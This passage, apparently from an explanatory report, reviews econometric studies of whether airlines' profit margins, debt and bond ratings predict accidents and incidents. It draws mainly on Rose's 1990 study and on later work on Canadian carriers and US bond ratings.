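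*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) worked around the small number of years available by using monthly totals and counting serious incidents as well as accidents. It compared the resulting 1,628 events at US Part 121 carriers between June 1990 and December 2014 with fuel prices, interest rates, stock market volatility and industrial production. A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with 8–9% more events three months later. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also associated with more events. Fuel prices are a useful measure of financial pressure because accidents at US airlines can hardly affect them, which largely rules out reverse causation.

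The fuel result is fragile, though, because it was statistically significant only with a three-month delay, whereas the results for interest rates and volatility held up with other delays. The estimated fuel effect is also surprisingly large. Fuel makes up 20–30% of airlines' operating costs, so a 10% price rise would lower a typical margin by two or three percentage points if airlines could not raise fares. Rose's coefficient would then imply 2–3% more accidents, about a third of the increase Stamolampros found.

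Stamolampros attributes the effect to managers' decisions more than to stressed employees. Months with more workplace safety violations per inspection had more accidents and incidents, but months with lower staff satisfaction did not clearly have more. The satisfaction ratings covered only 80 months, against 286 for the violations, so that part of the study was more likely to miss a real effect. All the accident figures are industry totals, so they cannot show whether the extra events happened at the airlines in financial distress.

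### More incidents, less reliable counts

Incidents are far more common than accidents. The airlines in Rose's 1990 study had about 3 accidents per million departures in 1980–86 and 87 reported incidents per million in 1981–86. At that incident rate, the airlines would reach 1,450 incidents in 17 million departures, less than three years of flying at the 1985 level.

But incident counts depend on reporting. Whether an event was hazardous is partly a matter of judgement, and unreported incidents are hard to detect. A careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one and so look more dangerous. Incidents also include more events that may be the fault of air traffic controllers, such as two aircraft passing too close together.

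According to *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, FAA officials have acknowledged that figures for near misses are highly sensitive to the reporting system. Reports dropped after the FAA withdrew immunity. GAO found that reports of near collisions rose from 475 in 1983 to 857 in 1987, partly because the FAA changed its follow-up procedures in 1985. Only 38 of the 857 involved two airliners, and the database did not record who or what had caused them.

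Incident data may be missing reports from international flights. In Rose's incident data, these flights had only 1–5% of the incidents expected on comparable domestic flights, yet in her accident data they were riskier than domestic ones. She thought this was probably due in part to poor reporting from outside US airspace.

Errors unrelated to an airline's finances mostly make the results less precise. Reporting that changes with finances is a bigger problem. Suppose a poor airline has 100 incidents per million departures and reports 60% of them, while a rich one has 80 and reports 90%. The recorded rates are then 60 for the poor airline and 72 for the rich one, so the more dangerous airline looks safer. Rose considered this kind of bias the most likely, in which case incident data would understate any link between low profits and danger.

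The bias could also run the other way. Rose's incident data came from an FAA database that included incidents reported by the FAA as well as by airlines. According to GAO, the FAA considered an airline's financial condition important when deciding whether to inspect it more intensively. If inspectors watched struggling airlines more closely, they may have recorded more of those airlines' incidents even where the true risk was no higher. Rose compared each airline with its own average, which removes lasting differences in reporting but not a change in scrutiny that begins when the airline starts losing money. Stamolampros tried to limit the problem by using only the serious incidents in the NTSB's database, since airlines may have more discretion over what they report to the FAA.

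## Profit margins and accidents at 35 airlines

In her 1990 study, Rose relied mainly on accidents because airlines can leave incidents out of their reports but can hardly hide a wrecked aircraft or a badly injured passenger. Accidents are rare, so she followed 35 airlines over 30 years to have enough of them to study.

All 35 airlines were large US carriers that flew scheduled passenger services between 1957 and 1986. The sample excludes commuter airlines, charter companies and cargo carriers because data on them were lacking and their operations were not comparable. Eleven of the 35 left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers or takeovers, and nine began scheduled interstate service only after 1978. Partly because of these exits and late entries, the data contain 726 airline-years rather than the 1,050 that 35 airlines would produce in 30 years.

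Rose paired each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin from the year before. An airline that stops flying has no accident record for the following year, so the comparison omits its last margin, which may be its worst.

### Allowing for other causes

An airline's accident rate depends on where and how it flies as well as on what it spends on safety. Rose controlled for five operating conditions.

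| Condition | Why it could matter | Estimated difference in the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight length | Longer flights are exposed to risk for longer | 28% higher if flights average 350 miles more |
| Experience, in miles flown since 1954 | Airlines may learn to fly more safely, or to be equally safe for less money | Lower with more experience, but not distinguishable from zero |
| International share of flights | Foreign airports may be riskier | 35% higher for foreign flights |
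| Alaskan carrier | Harsh climate and operating conditions | About three and a half times as high |
| Year | Technology, congestion, air traffic control and regulation change for all airlines | About 7% lower each year |

She handled the last condition in two ways. One version of the model has a steady downward trend. The main version gives each year its own average, so the industry's accident rate can rise or fall freely. This version compares airlines with one another in the same year, so a recession that hurts all of them equally cannot create a link between margins and accidents. The estimate therefore also leaves out any danger that such a recession might add at every airline.

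Rose did not control for maintenance spending, training or the age of the aircraft. She lacked good data on them, and including them could also have hidden part of the effect of finances on accidents, since a poor airline is supposed to become more dangerous by cutting maintenance and training or keeping older aircraft. Her model is what economists call reduced-form, meaning that it relates finances directly to accidents without the steps in between. It can show that less profitable airlines have more accidents, but not what those airlines did differently.

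### The main estimate

Rose found that airlines with higher margins in one year tended to have fewer accidents in the next. The main estimate of the margin's coefficient is −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher is associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981–86, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. If all large US airlines had raised their margins by this much in the mid-1980s, they could have expected one or two fewer accidents a year.

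The 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from −2.02 to +0.08. Across that range, a margin 7.6 points higher goes with anything from 14% fewer accidents to slightly more. Because the interval includes zero, the basic result is not significant at the 5% level, though it is at the 10% level. If margins had no connection with accidents, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

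A two-sided test seems fairer than a one-sided test because higher margins could also have accompanied more accidents, for instance if airlines raised their margins by deferring maintenance. A one-sided test would count only estimates in the direction that critics of deregulation had predicted, which would halve the 7% to less than 4%.

Rose reports that the result held when she changed the model, for example by using the steady trend. She also tried other financial measures, but they added little. The accident data were too sparse to show which kind of financial weakness matters most. Her coefficient is an average for all 35 airlines, and the link appeared stronger at the smaller ones.

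The model applies the same increase in accidents, about 1%, to each percentage point of lost margin, whether an airline slips from 12% to 11% or from −5% to −6%. On that assumption, an airline whose margin fell from 5% to −15% would have about 21% more accidents. A fall that large is more than two and a half standard deviations, so the data contain few examples to check the estimate against. If risk rises sharply only near bankruptcy, as the theory of limited liability predicts, the model would underestimate the increase for that airline and overestimate it for healthy ones.

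### Fatal accidents

About one in eight of the accidents in the data was fatal. In Rose's 1991 survey, a profit margin five percentage points higher is associated with about 5% fewer accidents overall and more than 15% fewer fatal accidents. The estimate for fatal accidents is less precise than the estimate for all accidents, but it is statistically significant.

A good deal of the threefold difference may be due to chance. With about 120 fatal accidents, the rough formula from the previous section gives a standard error of 1.2. An estimate would have to be about −2.4 or lower to be significant at the 5% level, and about −2.0 or lower at the 10% level. Even −2.0 is twice the coefficient for all accidents, so if the true effect on fatal accidents were the same as on accidents in general, only an exaggerated estimate could have reached significance.

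Rose combined fatal and nonfatal accidents because she thought the same underlying process probably produced both. A botched landing may break one passenger's leg or kill everyone aboard, depending on what is at the end of the runway. If she was right, the true effect on fatal accidents is probably closer to 5% than to 15%.

Experience also seemed to matter more for fatal accidents. In one version of the model, each additional billion miles an airline had flown was associated with about a fifth fewer fatal accidents. If the model had left out experience, the effect of a new airline's inexperience could have looked like an effect of its poor finances.

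### A study of 105 airlines

William Evans of the University of Maryland studied the same question in an unpublished 1989 manuscript. He covered 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987, three times as many as Rose but over a shorter period. Rose reports that his estimates of the profit margin's effect were nearly identical to hers but less precise, and that the relation he found was marginally significant.

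This makes it less likely that her result depended on which 35 airlines she chose. However, the two studies are not independent, because they share 17 years and both count the same accidents in those years for any large airline they have in common.

Evans also compared accidents with the same year's margin rather than the previous year's. A crash can reduce that year's profit, so his method could produce a negative coefficient even if finances had no effect on safety. Large crash costs should have made his estimate noticeably larger than Rose's. The two were about the same size, so crash costs may not have distorted his estimate much, although both estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

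He also compared the accident rates of airlines that began flying after deregulation with those of established airlines. Rose recalculated the result from his coefficients: the new airlines had 44% of the established airlines' accident rate, other things being equal. The result was similar whether he counted only completely new companies or also those that had previously flown charters or within a single state. He suggested that regulators may have watched newly certified airlines more closely. His finding makes it hard to attribute the link between margins and accidents to new airlines being both poorer and more accident-prone.

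### Comparing each airline with itself

Stamolampros cites Rose's study among those that capture how pressure on a firm affects its accident record. Showing such an effect requires ruling out the possibility that profitable airlines are simply better managed. For example, a well-run airline might have a margin of 8% and two accidents per million departures every year, while a badly run one has a margin of 2% and four accidents. Comparing the two would suggest that profits make an airline safer, even though profits had no effect on either airline's safety.

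Rose dealt with this by using carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own average. The method takes an airline's total accidents over the whole period as given and uses how they are spread over the years. The two airlines in the example would contribute nothing to the estimate, because their margins never change.

Suppose Midland makes the same number of flights in two years, one following a margin of 5% and the other following a margin of 1%. With a coefficient of −0.97 and nothing else changing, any accident in those two years has a 51% chance of falling in the year after the 1% margin. If the margin fell by 15 points instead of 4, the chance would be about 54%. Midland would contribute a little to the overall pattern, and such small differences can become detectable over hundreds of accidents at many airlines.

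When Rose compared each airline only with itself, the coefficient on profit margin became larger and more precise. The link should have disappeared if it existed only because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and keeping aircraft safe, so she took this as strong evidence against that explanation.

Airlines with longer flights had more accidents per departure, but a given airline did not become noticeably riskier in years when its flights were longer. Rose concluded that an airline's usual routes probably mattered more than yearly changes in them. The link between profit margins and accidents, however, persisted when each airline was compared with itself over time, which suggests that it does not only reflect lasting differences between airlines.

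Fixed effects also weaken the explanation that safety leads to profits, rather than the reverse. An airline that has spent heavily on safety for years may have few accidents and be able to charge higher fares, which raise its margin. This too is largely a lasting difference between airlines, which fixed effects remove.

The gain in precision is harder to understand, because comparing each airline only with itself discards much of the variation in the data. That usually makes estimates less precise, as it did for most of Rose's other variables. She included the comparison mainly to check that the basic model gave consistent answers. It is good support for the main result but not a safe replacement for it.

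The method also cannot remove temporary differences between airlines. A new chief executive who neglects both finances and maintenance, a badly handled merger, or a hasty expansion could cause a drop in profits followed by a rise in accidents. If an airline had several accidents over two or three years, the early ones could also reduce profits before the later ones happened. Golbe had tested whether profits could be treated as independent of accidents and found no evidence against it, though her samples were small.

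Rose wrote that the fixed-effects results support a causal interpretation, but she did not treat the matter as settled. She argued that if a shortage of money makes airlines less safe, researchers should find similar effects on airlines' safety spending and on other aspects of their quality.

### Before and after 1978

None of these results depends on deregulation, and most of the 30 years came before it. Deregulation could have made flying more dangerous through airlines' finances, either by lowering their margins or by making their safety more sensitive to margins, for example by removing the expectation that regulators would protect a struggling airline.

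Rose estimated the relation between profit margins and accidents separately for ten years before deregulation and ten years after it. Both estimates were negative, but they were too imprecise to show a change in the relation. Each had a standard error of roughly 1.1, so the standard error of the difference was about 1.5, and only a change of about 3 in the coefficient would be statistically significant. If a margin one percentage point higher had gone with 1% fewer accidents before deregulation, it would have had to go with about 4% fewer afterwards for the change to be significant. Her formal test did not reject the hypothesis that the relation was the same in both periods.

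The study therefore does not show that the link between profits and accidents began or grew after 1978, but it could easily have missed a doubling or even a tripling of that link.

An earlier version of the work gives some reason to think that the link is older than deregulation. In 1987 Rose had analysed a smaller set of airlines with ordinary regressions. For 1955–82 as a whole, her basic estimate implied only about 3% fewer accidents for a margin ten points higher, and it was not statistically significant, though some variants were. Splitting the years gave an uneven picture:

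| Period | Estimated effect of a higher margin | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–64 | Large reduction in accidents | Yes |
| 1965–74 | Almost none | No |
| 1975–82 | Large reduction in accidents | No |

The clearest result comes from a decade when the Civil Aeronautics Board still controlled fares and routes, but the pattern is too inconsistent to be strong evidence. In the same paper, Rose compared the accident rates of more and less profitable airlines without any controls. The more profitable group had significantly fewer accidents in 1965–69 and 1980–83, but significantly more in 1955–59, even though the regression for those years associates higher profits with fewer accidents. The 1955–59 result may reflect the routes that profitable airlines flew at the time, and it shows how much the answer can depend on the controls.

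The 1990 model also estimates the industry's average accident rate for each year, after allowing for airlines' routes, experience and margins. Rose found no increase in this rate after deregulation in 1978 or after the air traffic controllers' strike in 1981.

Deregulation could still have raised risk by lowering margins. Rose did not estimate how much it had changed them, and she wrote that her results were not an argument for or against deregulation. Judging deregulation would also require knowing whether airlines had provided too much or too little safety under regulation. Her coefficient implies that if deregulation had lowered every airline's margin by five percentage points, the accident rate would have been about 5% higher than otherwise, which is less than its average annual decline.

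## Why the link appears mainly among smaller airlines

The estimate of about 1% more accidents for each lost point of margin is an average over 35 very different airlines. Some, like United, made more than 225,000 departures a year, while others served mainly Alaska or Hawaii. Rose therefore let the effect of profits vary with an airline's size, measured by its average annual departures over the whole period.

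| Group | Average departures a year | Airlines | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 15 | All Alaskan, Hawaiian and territorial airlines, plus Northeast, Air California, Air Florida, Capitol International, World, Midway Airlines and New York Air |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | Braniff, Continental, Frontier, Pan American, People Express and nine others |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 6 | American, Delta, Eastern, Trans World Airlines, United and USAir |

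Rose left out all commuter airlines and most regional ones, so even the airlines she classed as small were among the larger firms in the industry. They had little in common apart from size. Eight of the fifteen were Alaskan, Hawaiian or territorial airlines, most of which had flown for decades under regulation. The other seven included Northeast, an old trunk airline whose records end in 1971, and newcomers to interstate service such as New York Air.

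### Accidents by size

The smaller the airline, the more strongly its accidents seemed to be linked to its profits. The table shows the coefficient on profit margin in Rose's basic model and in the version that compares each airline only with itself. It also shows the change in accidents that each coefficient implies for a margin 10 percentage points lower.

| Group | Basic coefficient | Change in accidents | Coefficient with carrier fixed effects | Change in accidents |
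|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.282 | 26% more | −2.777 | 32% more |
| Medium | −0.853 | 9% more | −1.803 | 20% more |
| Large | 0.017 | Almost none | −0.685 | 7% more |

Suppose a small airline makes 50,000 departures a year, as Midland does. At the 1981–86 average of 3.42 accidents per million departures, it can expect 0.17 accidents a year. If its margin falls by 10 points, the basic coefficient implies an increase of about 26%, to 0.21, or one extra accident every 23 years. Even if all fifteen small airlines were this size and their margins all fell by 10 points in the same year, together they could expect less than one extra accident that year.

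With effects this small, Rose could not reject the hypothesis that size makes no difference. If that hypothesis were true, chance would produce differences as large as those in the basic model about 23% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger when each airline is compared with itself over time. The coefficients for small and medium airlines are then statistically significant, and the coefficients for small and large airlines differ by about 2.1. If the errors in those two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.1, so it falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

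The basic estimate for large airlines is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out an effect of finances on safety. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to +2.0, and the average effect for all 35 airlines is well within that range. Large airlines' margins also varied less than small ones', so their records provide less evidence of what happens when profits collapse. For fatal accidents alone, the coefficient is about the same for large airlines (−2.8) as for medium ones (−2.6), and it is −6.0 for small airlines. All three estimates have standard errors above 3, so they neither confirm nor contradict the pattern.

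Small airlines were not more dangerous in general. Among airlines that were breaking even and had similar routes and experience, estimated accident rates differed across the three size groups by no more than about 12%, which is well within chance. The groups differed in how much an airline's accident risk changed with its profits.

### Incidents by size

The accident data did not show clearly whether size matters, so Rose turned to incident reports from 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986 (137 airline-years), comparing each airline with its own average. A margin 10 percentage points lower went with 52% more reported incidents at small airlines, 31% more at medium ones and 7% fewer at large ones (the coefficients were −4.187, −2.719 and +0.730). For a small airline with 50,000 departures a year and the average rate of 87 incidents per million departures, a 52% increase would mean between six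 and seven incidents a year instead of about four. Rose could reject the hypothesis that the effect was the same for all sizes at the 0.5% level.

The positive sign for large airlines is odd because it seems to mean that they had more incidents after profitable years. One possible reason is that large airlines report incidents more fully when they can afford to. Another is that new air traffic control software began automatically reporting violations of the minimum distance between aircraft in the mid-1980s. Rose's model removes the average rise in reported incidents each year, but large airlines may have had a larger rise than others because they did more of their flying in busy airspace. If their profits were recovering from the early 1980s recession at the same time, the model would link higher profits with more incidents.

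Rose also added interest coverage and working capital to the model. Working capital is the assets an airline can soon turn into cash, minus the bills due soon, as a share of total assets. An airline with more of either should find it easier to pay for safety, but only the results for medium airlines fit that expectation on both measures.

| Holding the margin constant | Small airlines | Medium airlines | Large airlines |
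|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest coverage | More incidents | Fewer incidents | Fewer incidents |
| More working capital | More incidents | Fewer incidents | More incidents |

The result for small airlines' interest coverage can largely be explained by its overlap with operating margin. Both measures rise with operating profit, so their effects are hard to separate. When Rose added coverage, the margin's coefficient for small airlines doubled to −8.35, and the positive coefficient on coverage offset much of the increase. A one-standard-deviation rise in both measures implies about 26% fewer incidents, close to the 28% implied by margin alone in the simpler model. The working capital results have no such simple explanation, and Rose found the positive coefficients difficult to interpret.

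### Are the incident estimates as precise as they look?

The published standard errors for the three margin coefficients, 0.46, 0.16 and 0.14, are hard to believe. They would make all three coefficients overwhelmingly significant. At 87 incidents per million departures, the 26 airlines are unlikely to have reported many more than 3,300 incidents in six years. Even if the large airlines had reported all of these, the rough formula used earlier for accidents would give a standard error of about 0.37 for that group, well over twice the published figure.

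Rose's likelihood-ratio tests also suggest that the published standard errors are too small. These tests measure how much worse a model fits the data under a restriction, such as equal effects for airlines of all sizes. They do not use the standard errors, but in large samples they should produce roughly the same result as a test that does. For equal effects, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 10.9, and anything above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level. The published standard errors imply a statistic of more than 300.

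The results for interest coverage conflict in the same way. All three coefficients are clearly different from zero judging by their standard errors, but the likelihood-ratio test does not reject the hypothesis that all three are zero.

Standard errors about four or five times larger would roughly reconcile the two kinds of test. The margin's effect would then still be clear for medium airlines and borderline for small ones. The positive coefficient for large airlines could easily be due to chance, so its odd sign would be less of a problem, but the incident data would also be less decisive than Rose thought. The likelihood-ratio test may overstate the evidence because it assumes that incidents occur independently. That assumption could fail if, for example, a campaign to improve reporting produced many reports from one airline at once.

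There is still reasonable evidence that the link is stronger among small and medium airlines than among the largest ones. It is much less clear that small airlines differ from medium ones.

### Why size might matter

Rose suggested that small and medium airlines have more freedom to choose how much they spend on safety, so their spending may rise and fall more with their profits. She suggested that large airlines might have less freedom because the public may know more about them, they may find it easier to raise money, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Her data do not strongly support any of these reasons.

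**Public information.** A large airline's accident record is more informative than a small one's. At 3.42 accidents per million departures, an airline with 50,000 departures a year has about one accident in six years, and one with 500,000 has about ten. If the risk doubled at both, the small airline could expect two accidents in six years, which could easily be bad luck, while the large one could expect twenty. Even at the large airline, passengers would need years to notice the change. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* reports an overwhelming consensus among researchers that accident and incident rates can reveal little about differences between individual airlines. If large airlines are more careful because the public is better informed about them, the information probably comes from other sources, such as news coverage.

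Small airlines with more working capital had more incidents, when they should have had fewer if a lack of cash were the main problem. This is only weak evidence against that explanation because there are doubts about the incident estimates.

Small airlines were in worse financial shape. In 1981–86 their operating margin averaged −0.8%, compared with 2.3% for large airlines, and their operating profits averaged only 0.4 times their interest payments, compared with 2.1 times for large ones. If accident risk rises steeply only near bankruptcy, small airlines could have shown a stronger link because more of them were close to failing. Rose's model cannot separate the effect of being small from the effect of being close to bankruptcy.

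One possible explanation is that the FAA paid more attention to large airlines. Savage cites the agency's admission that in the early 1980s, while it was busy certifying new airlines and aircraft, it left routine inspection and surveillance "mostly" undone. When it began major safety audits in 1984, the large fines that followed went to well-known airlines, which fits this explanation. However, Evans suspected that the FAA watched newly certified airlines closely, and several of Rose's small airlines were new.

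Savage's further explanation is that an airline's safety can depend partly on investments it made in better years. An airline now close to bankruptcy may once have hired highly qualified staff, trained them well and bought new aircraft, and it may take years of cuts to undo the benefit. Eastern, Pan American and Continental all had severe financial difficulties in the early 1980s, yet those years were among the safest on record for the industry. Savage thinks luck also played a part in that record. A recently founded airline would have fewer past investments to rely on, so cuts might harm its safety sooner.

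### Size or type of airline?

The pattern may also reflect which airlines happened to be small. Rose's 1987 paper grouped airlines by type instead of size. Higher profits went with fewer accidents among the Alaskan, Hawaiian and territorial airlines and among the trunks, which included most of the largest airlines, but only the first of these results was statistically significant. Among local service airlines, such as Ozark and Piedmont, higher profits went with more accidents. The link therefore did not consistently weaken as airline size increased. The 1987 method was cruder than the 1990 model, but its results suggest that the Alaskan, Hawaiian and territorial airlines may account for much of the link among small airlines.

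Savage offers another possible explanation, based on when airlines could afford safer jets. About three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, and in the 1960s and 1970s richer airlines could replace older aircraft with these jets sooner. If small airlines depended more on a good year to pay for new jets, their accident rates would depend more on their profits. Money would still affect safety, but through aircraft purchases rather than cuts to maintenance or training. This explanation does not easily account for the incident results, which all come from 1981–86.

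### Commuter airlines

The smallest airlines are missing from all of this evidence. Rose wrote in her 1991 survey that researchers lacked reliable financial data on commuter airlines. She expected a shortage of money to matter even more for these airlines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the trunk airlines. The rate for the 20 largest commuter airlines was 0.67. Small propeller aircraft and poorly equipped airports could explain much of the difference between commuter and trunk airlines, even if finances played no role.

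Two pieces of evidence suggest that the airlines' own practices also mattered. First, the FAA tightened its rules on commuter pilots, maintenance and equipment in 1978, and passenger deaths per boarding fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Part of that fall probably came from newer aircraft, since turboprops were replacing piston engines. Second, commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny (later USAir) matched the safety record of the jet airlines from 1970 to 1980. Rose doubted that easier routes and better equipment could fully explain this. An airline with a larger partner may have more support and supervision than an independent one of the same size.

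By the 1990s some commuter airlines had better records than the big jet airlines. Among scheduled Part 121 carriers in 1991–95, Savage found 24 accidents and incidents per million departures at commuter airlines, about 50 at established jet airlines and 76 at new jet airlines. Differences in reporting may account for part of the gap, but these figures are not evidence that small size is dangerous in itself.

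### Regional airlines after deregulation

A later study, Raghavan and Rhoades's *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (2005), used more data from the years after deregulation than earlier studies had. It also found that less profitable airlines had worse safety records, especially the smaller regional ones. This supports the pattern Rose found, in a period when airlines had to compete on price, although the regional airlines in the 2005 study are not the same group as Rose's small airlines.

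Raghavan and Rhoades also found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978 and worried that the industry's growth was outpacing improvements in safety. The increase may have come from the 1997 rule change, which moved many commuter flights into Part 121.

The timing does not fit. The table combines the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' figures for large airlines with those in its *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*, so moving an airline from one group to the other does not affect the totals.

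| Year | Part 121 accidents | Commuter accidents | Commuter miles flown (millions) | Combined accidents per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 24 | 15 | 450 | 0.72 |
| 1994 | 23 | 10 | 594 | 0.54 |
| 1995 | 36 | 12 | 550 | 0.77 |
| 1996 | 38 | 11 | 591 | 0.76 |
| 1997 | 49 | 16 | 252 | 0.94 |
| 1998 | 50 | 8 | 51 | 0.85 |
| 1999 | 52 | 13 | 42 | 0.95 |

Part 121 accidents jumped from 23 to 36 in 1995, two years before the commuter flights were reclassified, and the combined rate rose by about 75% between 1994 and 1999. The reclassified flights may have been safer than the rest of Part 121. Commuter flying fell by more than 90% between 1996 and 1998, but commuter accidents fell only from 11 to 8. If the flights that remained classified as commuter also had about eight accidents in 1996, the reclassified flights had about three in 540 million miles, a slightly lower rate than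 the Part 121 airlines had that year.

Reclassification therefore explains little of the increase, but the increase is weaker evidence than it seems that flying was becoming more dangerous. It came from nonfatal accidents. Part 121 carriers had four fatal accidents in 1994 and two in 1999, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The trend also depends heavily on the years chosen. NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008* gives 3.7 accidents per million departures in 1989 and 2.3 in 1992. For scheduled flights, Flight Safety Foundation (2010) gives 4.4 in 2000, 5.0 in 2003 and 2.1 in 2004. The combined rate per mile in 1999 was about half its 1980 level, mainly because commuter flying had become much safer.

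Regional airlines had five of the six fatal passenger accidents under Part 121 between August 2003 and 2009, according to AIN's *Q400 Crash Renews Scrutiny on Regional Airlines* (2009). That count does not show whether those airlines were short of money.

### ValuJet and the risks of new airlines

A small airline can be dangerous for reasons other than a shortage of money. In 1996 a DC-9 belonging to ValuJet, one of the new jet airlines of the 1990s, caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. The airline's operations were suspended because of reports of irregular maintenance and earlier in-flight problems, and senior FAA officials retired or resigned. Savage treats ValuJet as an example of poor FAA oversight of a new airline and does not mention it when he discusses financial pressure.

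Other evidence on new airlines suggests that inexperience can matter. Savage reports that poor certification of Air Florida's pilots contributed to its 1982 crash in Washington. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose surveyed, found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at new jet airlines, compared with 0.16 at the trunk airlines. The GAO found in 1996 that jet airlines less than five years old had more incidents and more FAA enforcement actions than older ones.

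Inexperience does not fully explain the pattern either. In Savage's figures for 1991–95, pilots at new airlines, including ValuJet, deviated from rules or instructions less often than pilots at established airlines, even though the new airlines had more accidents and incidents overall.

ValuJet's crash would support a link between financial distress and accidents only if the airline had been short of money beforehand. If it had been making healthy profits, the crash would show that an airline can neglect maintenance without being in distress.

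## Debt and bond ratings as measures of distress

Profit margins alone are not enough to determine whether an airline like ValuJet was in distress before a crash, because they leave out the airline's debt and prospects. Two later studies used measures that include more of this information. One related accidents to Canadian airlines' debts, and the other related accidents and incidents to American airlines' bond ratings.

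### What debt and ratings add

The debt-equity ratio is what a company owes divided by the value of its owners' stake. Suppose two airlines have the same operating margin and $240 million in assets each. The first owes $80 million, so its owners have a stake of $160 million and the ratio is 0.5. The second owes $130 million, so its owners have a stake of $110 million and the ratio is about 1.2. A study of margins would treat the two as equally well off. But if an uninsured crash cost $200 million, the first airline's owners would lose $160 million and the second's only $110 million. The ratio therefore shows how much of a loss the owners would bear, and the limited liability argument depends on this.

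A debt ratio calculated from company accounts can mislead. The book value of the owners' stake may differ greatly from the market value of their shares. Under the accounting rules of the 1980s and 1990s, many aircraft leases did not count as debt, so an airline could owe years of rent on its fleet and still look almost free of debt.

A bond rating is closer than a measure of debt to a judgement of whether the airline will survive, because analysts also consider what they expect to happen next. But it is still one agency's opinion, and agencies revise ratings only occasionally. The interest rate investors demand on the airline's bonds reflects their own view and can change daily.

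### Why debt could work in either direction

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) sets out a model in which more debt can make an airline either safer or less safe. Borrowing helps an airline make worthwhile investments, including in safety, but it also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss.

The two invented airlines show how both effects can arise. Each borrows another $40 million. The first uses it to buy newer aircraft, while the second, which is losing money, uses it to pay overdue wages and fuel bills.

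| | First airline | Second airline |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before and after the loan | $240 million, then $280 million | $240 million, then $240 million |
| Debt before and after | $80 million, then $120 million | $130 million, then $170 million |
| Owners' stake before and after | $160 million, then $160 million | $110 million, then $70 million |
| Debt-equity ratio before and after | 0.5, then 0.75 | 1.2, then 2.4 |

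The debt-equity ratio rose at both airlines, but only the second became more dangerous. The first got safer aircraft from its loan, and its owners had as much to lose as before. The second kept no assets from its loan, so its owners' stake fell from above $100 million to below it. In the earlier example of deferred maintenance, uninsured owners paid for the work only if they had more than that to lose.

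### The Canadian evidence

Dionne and colleagues tested the model on Canadian airlines, using Poisson models like Rose's. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the study's period as 1976 to 1987. It lists the financial measures as operating margin, debt-equity ratio and working capital, and the other variables as hours flown, speed, weather, airline size and time. Canada's main airline deregulation law took effect only in 1988, so any link between finances and accidents in these data did not depend on full deregulation.

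Many of the financial measures were statistically significant. Dionne and colleagues found that more debt went with greater safety among airlines in good financial condition, where the investment effect outweighed moral hazard. Among airlines in financial difficulty, moral hazard was the stronger effect, and more debt went with less safety.

A reversal like this could explain why a study might find no effect from debt. If extra debt lowers accidents by 10% at half the airlines and raises them by 10% at the other half, a model with a single debt coefficient will show almost no effect. The Canadian result also resembles the U-shaped pattern that Berg and Heider found among companies in general, in which moderately indebted firms took the least risk, though Berg and Heider explained their pattern differently.

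The result is weaker evidence that moral hazard was the cause, because a struggling airline with heavy debts may lack the cash for maintenance. Research on workplace injuries gives this explanation some support. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt and after unexpected drops in its cash flow, and fall after unexpected gains. They concluded that firms adjust spending on worker safety when short of finance. A brief gain in cash usually changes little about what owners would lose in a bankruptcy, so limited liability alone would not predict much of a fall in injuries. Passengers' safety could still respond differently from workers' safety, since a crash can ruin an airline, unlike a typical workplace injury.

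Later accounts differ on what the Canadian study found about profit margins. Groff (2008), in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, a research report for the NTSB, writes that higher profits were associated with more accidents at small airlines, which contradicts Rose. Pérez-Granja and colleagues describe the Canadian result as similar to Rose's and stronger at small airlines.

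Groff's version is plausible. Training and maintenance lower an airline's profits but can prevent accidents, and Groff reports that the Canadian airlines with higher maintenance spending per departure had fewer accidents. Among small airlines with similar debts and cash, a high margin may partly reflect low spending on maintenance. But because the two reviews give opposite accounts of the result for margins, the study is better evidence on debt than on margins.

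### Bond ratings and mishaps

Noronha and Singal's *Financial health and airline safety* (2004) began from a similar concern about owners' incentives. According to Groff, they also thought the methods of Rose and of Dionne and colleagues were not forward-looking enough. They therefore compared US airlines' bond ratings with their mishaps (accidents and incidents) in the following months. Their data ran from 1983 to 1998, entirely after deregulation, and they controlled for departures, international revenues and time.

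Airlines with better ratings had significantly fewer mishaps. On average, a rating one whole letter higher, such as A instead of BBB, was associated with a 10% lower probability of a mishap. Pérez-Granja and colleagues state the reverse in their introduction, that financially strong airlines are more likely to have an accident, but they report the result correctly in their literature review.

If every letter makes the same proportional difference, an airline rated CCC would have about 37% more mishaps than one rated BBB, three letters higher. But the differences may be uneven. Defaults are rare among companies rated A or BBB and common among those rated CCC, so the chance of survival drops much more over the last steps down the scale. If airlines become careless only when they are close to failing, most of the extra risk should appear at the bottom of the scale, where an average of 10% per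 letter would understate it.

Most of the mishaps were probably incidents rather than accidents. At the rates in Rose's data from the 1980s, an airline with 500,000 departures a year would have about 45 mishaps, only one or two of them accidents. With a rating one letter higher, it would have four or five fewer mishaps a year, and nearly all of that difference would be in incidents.
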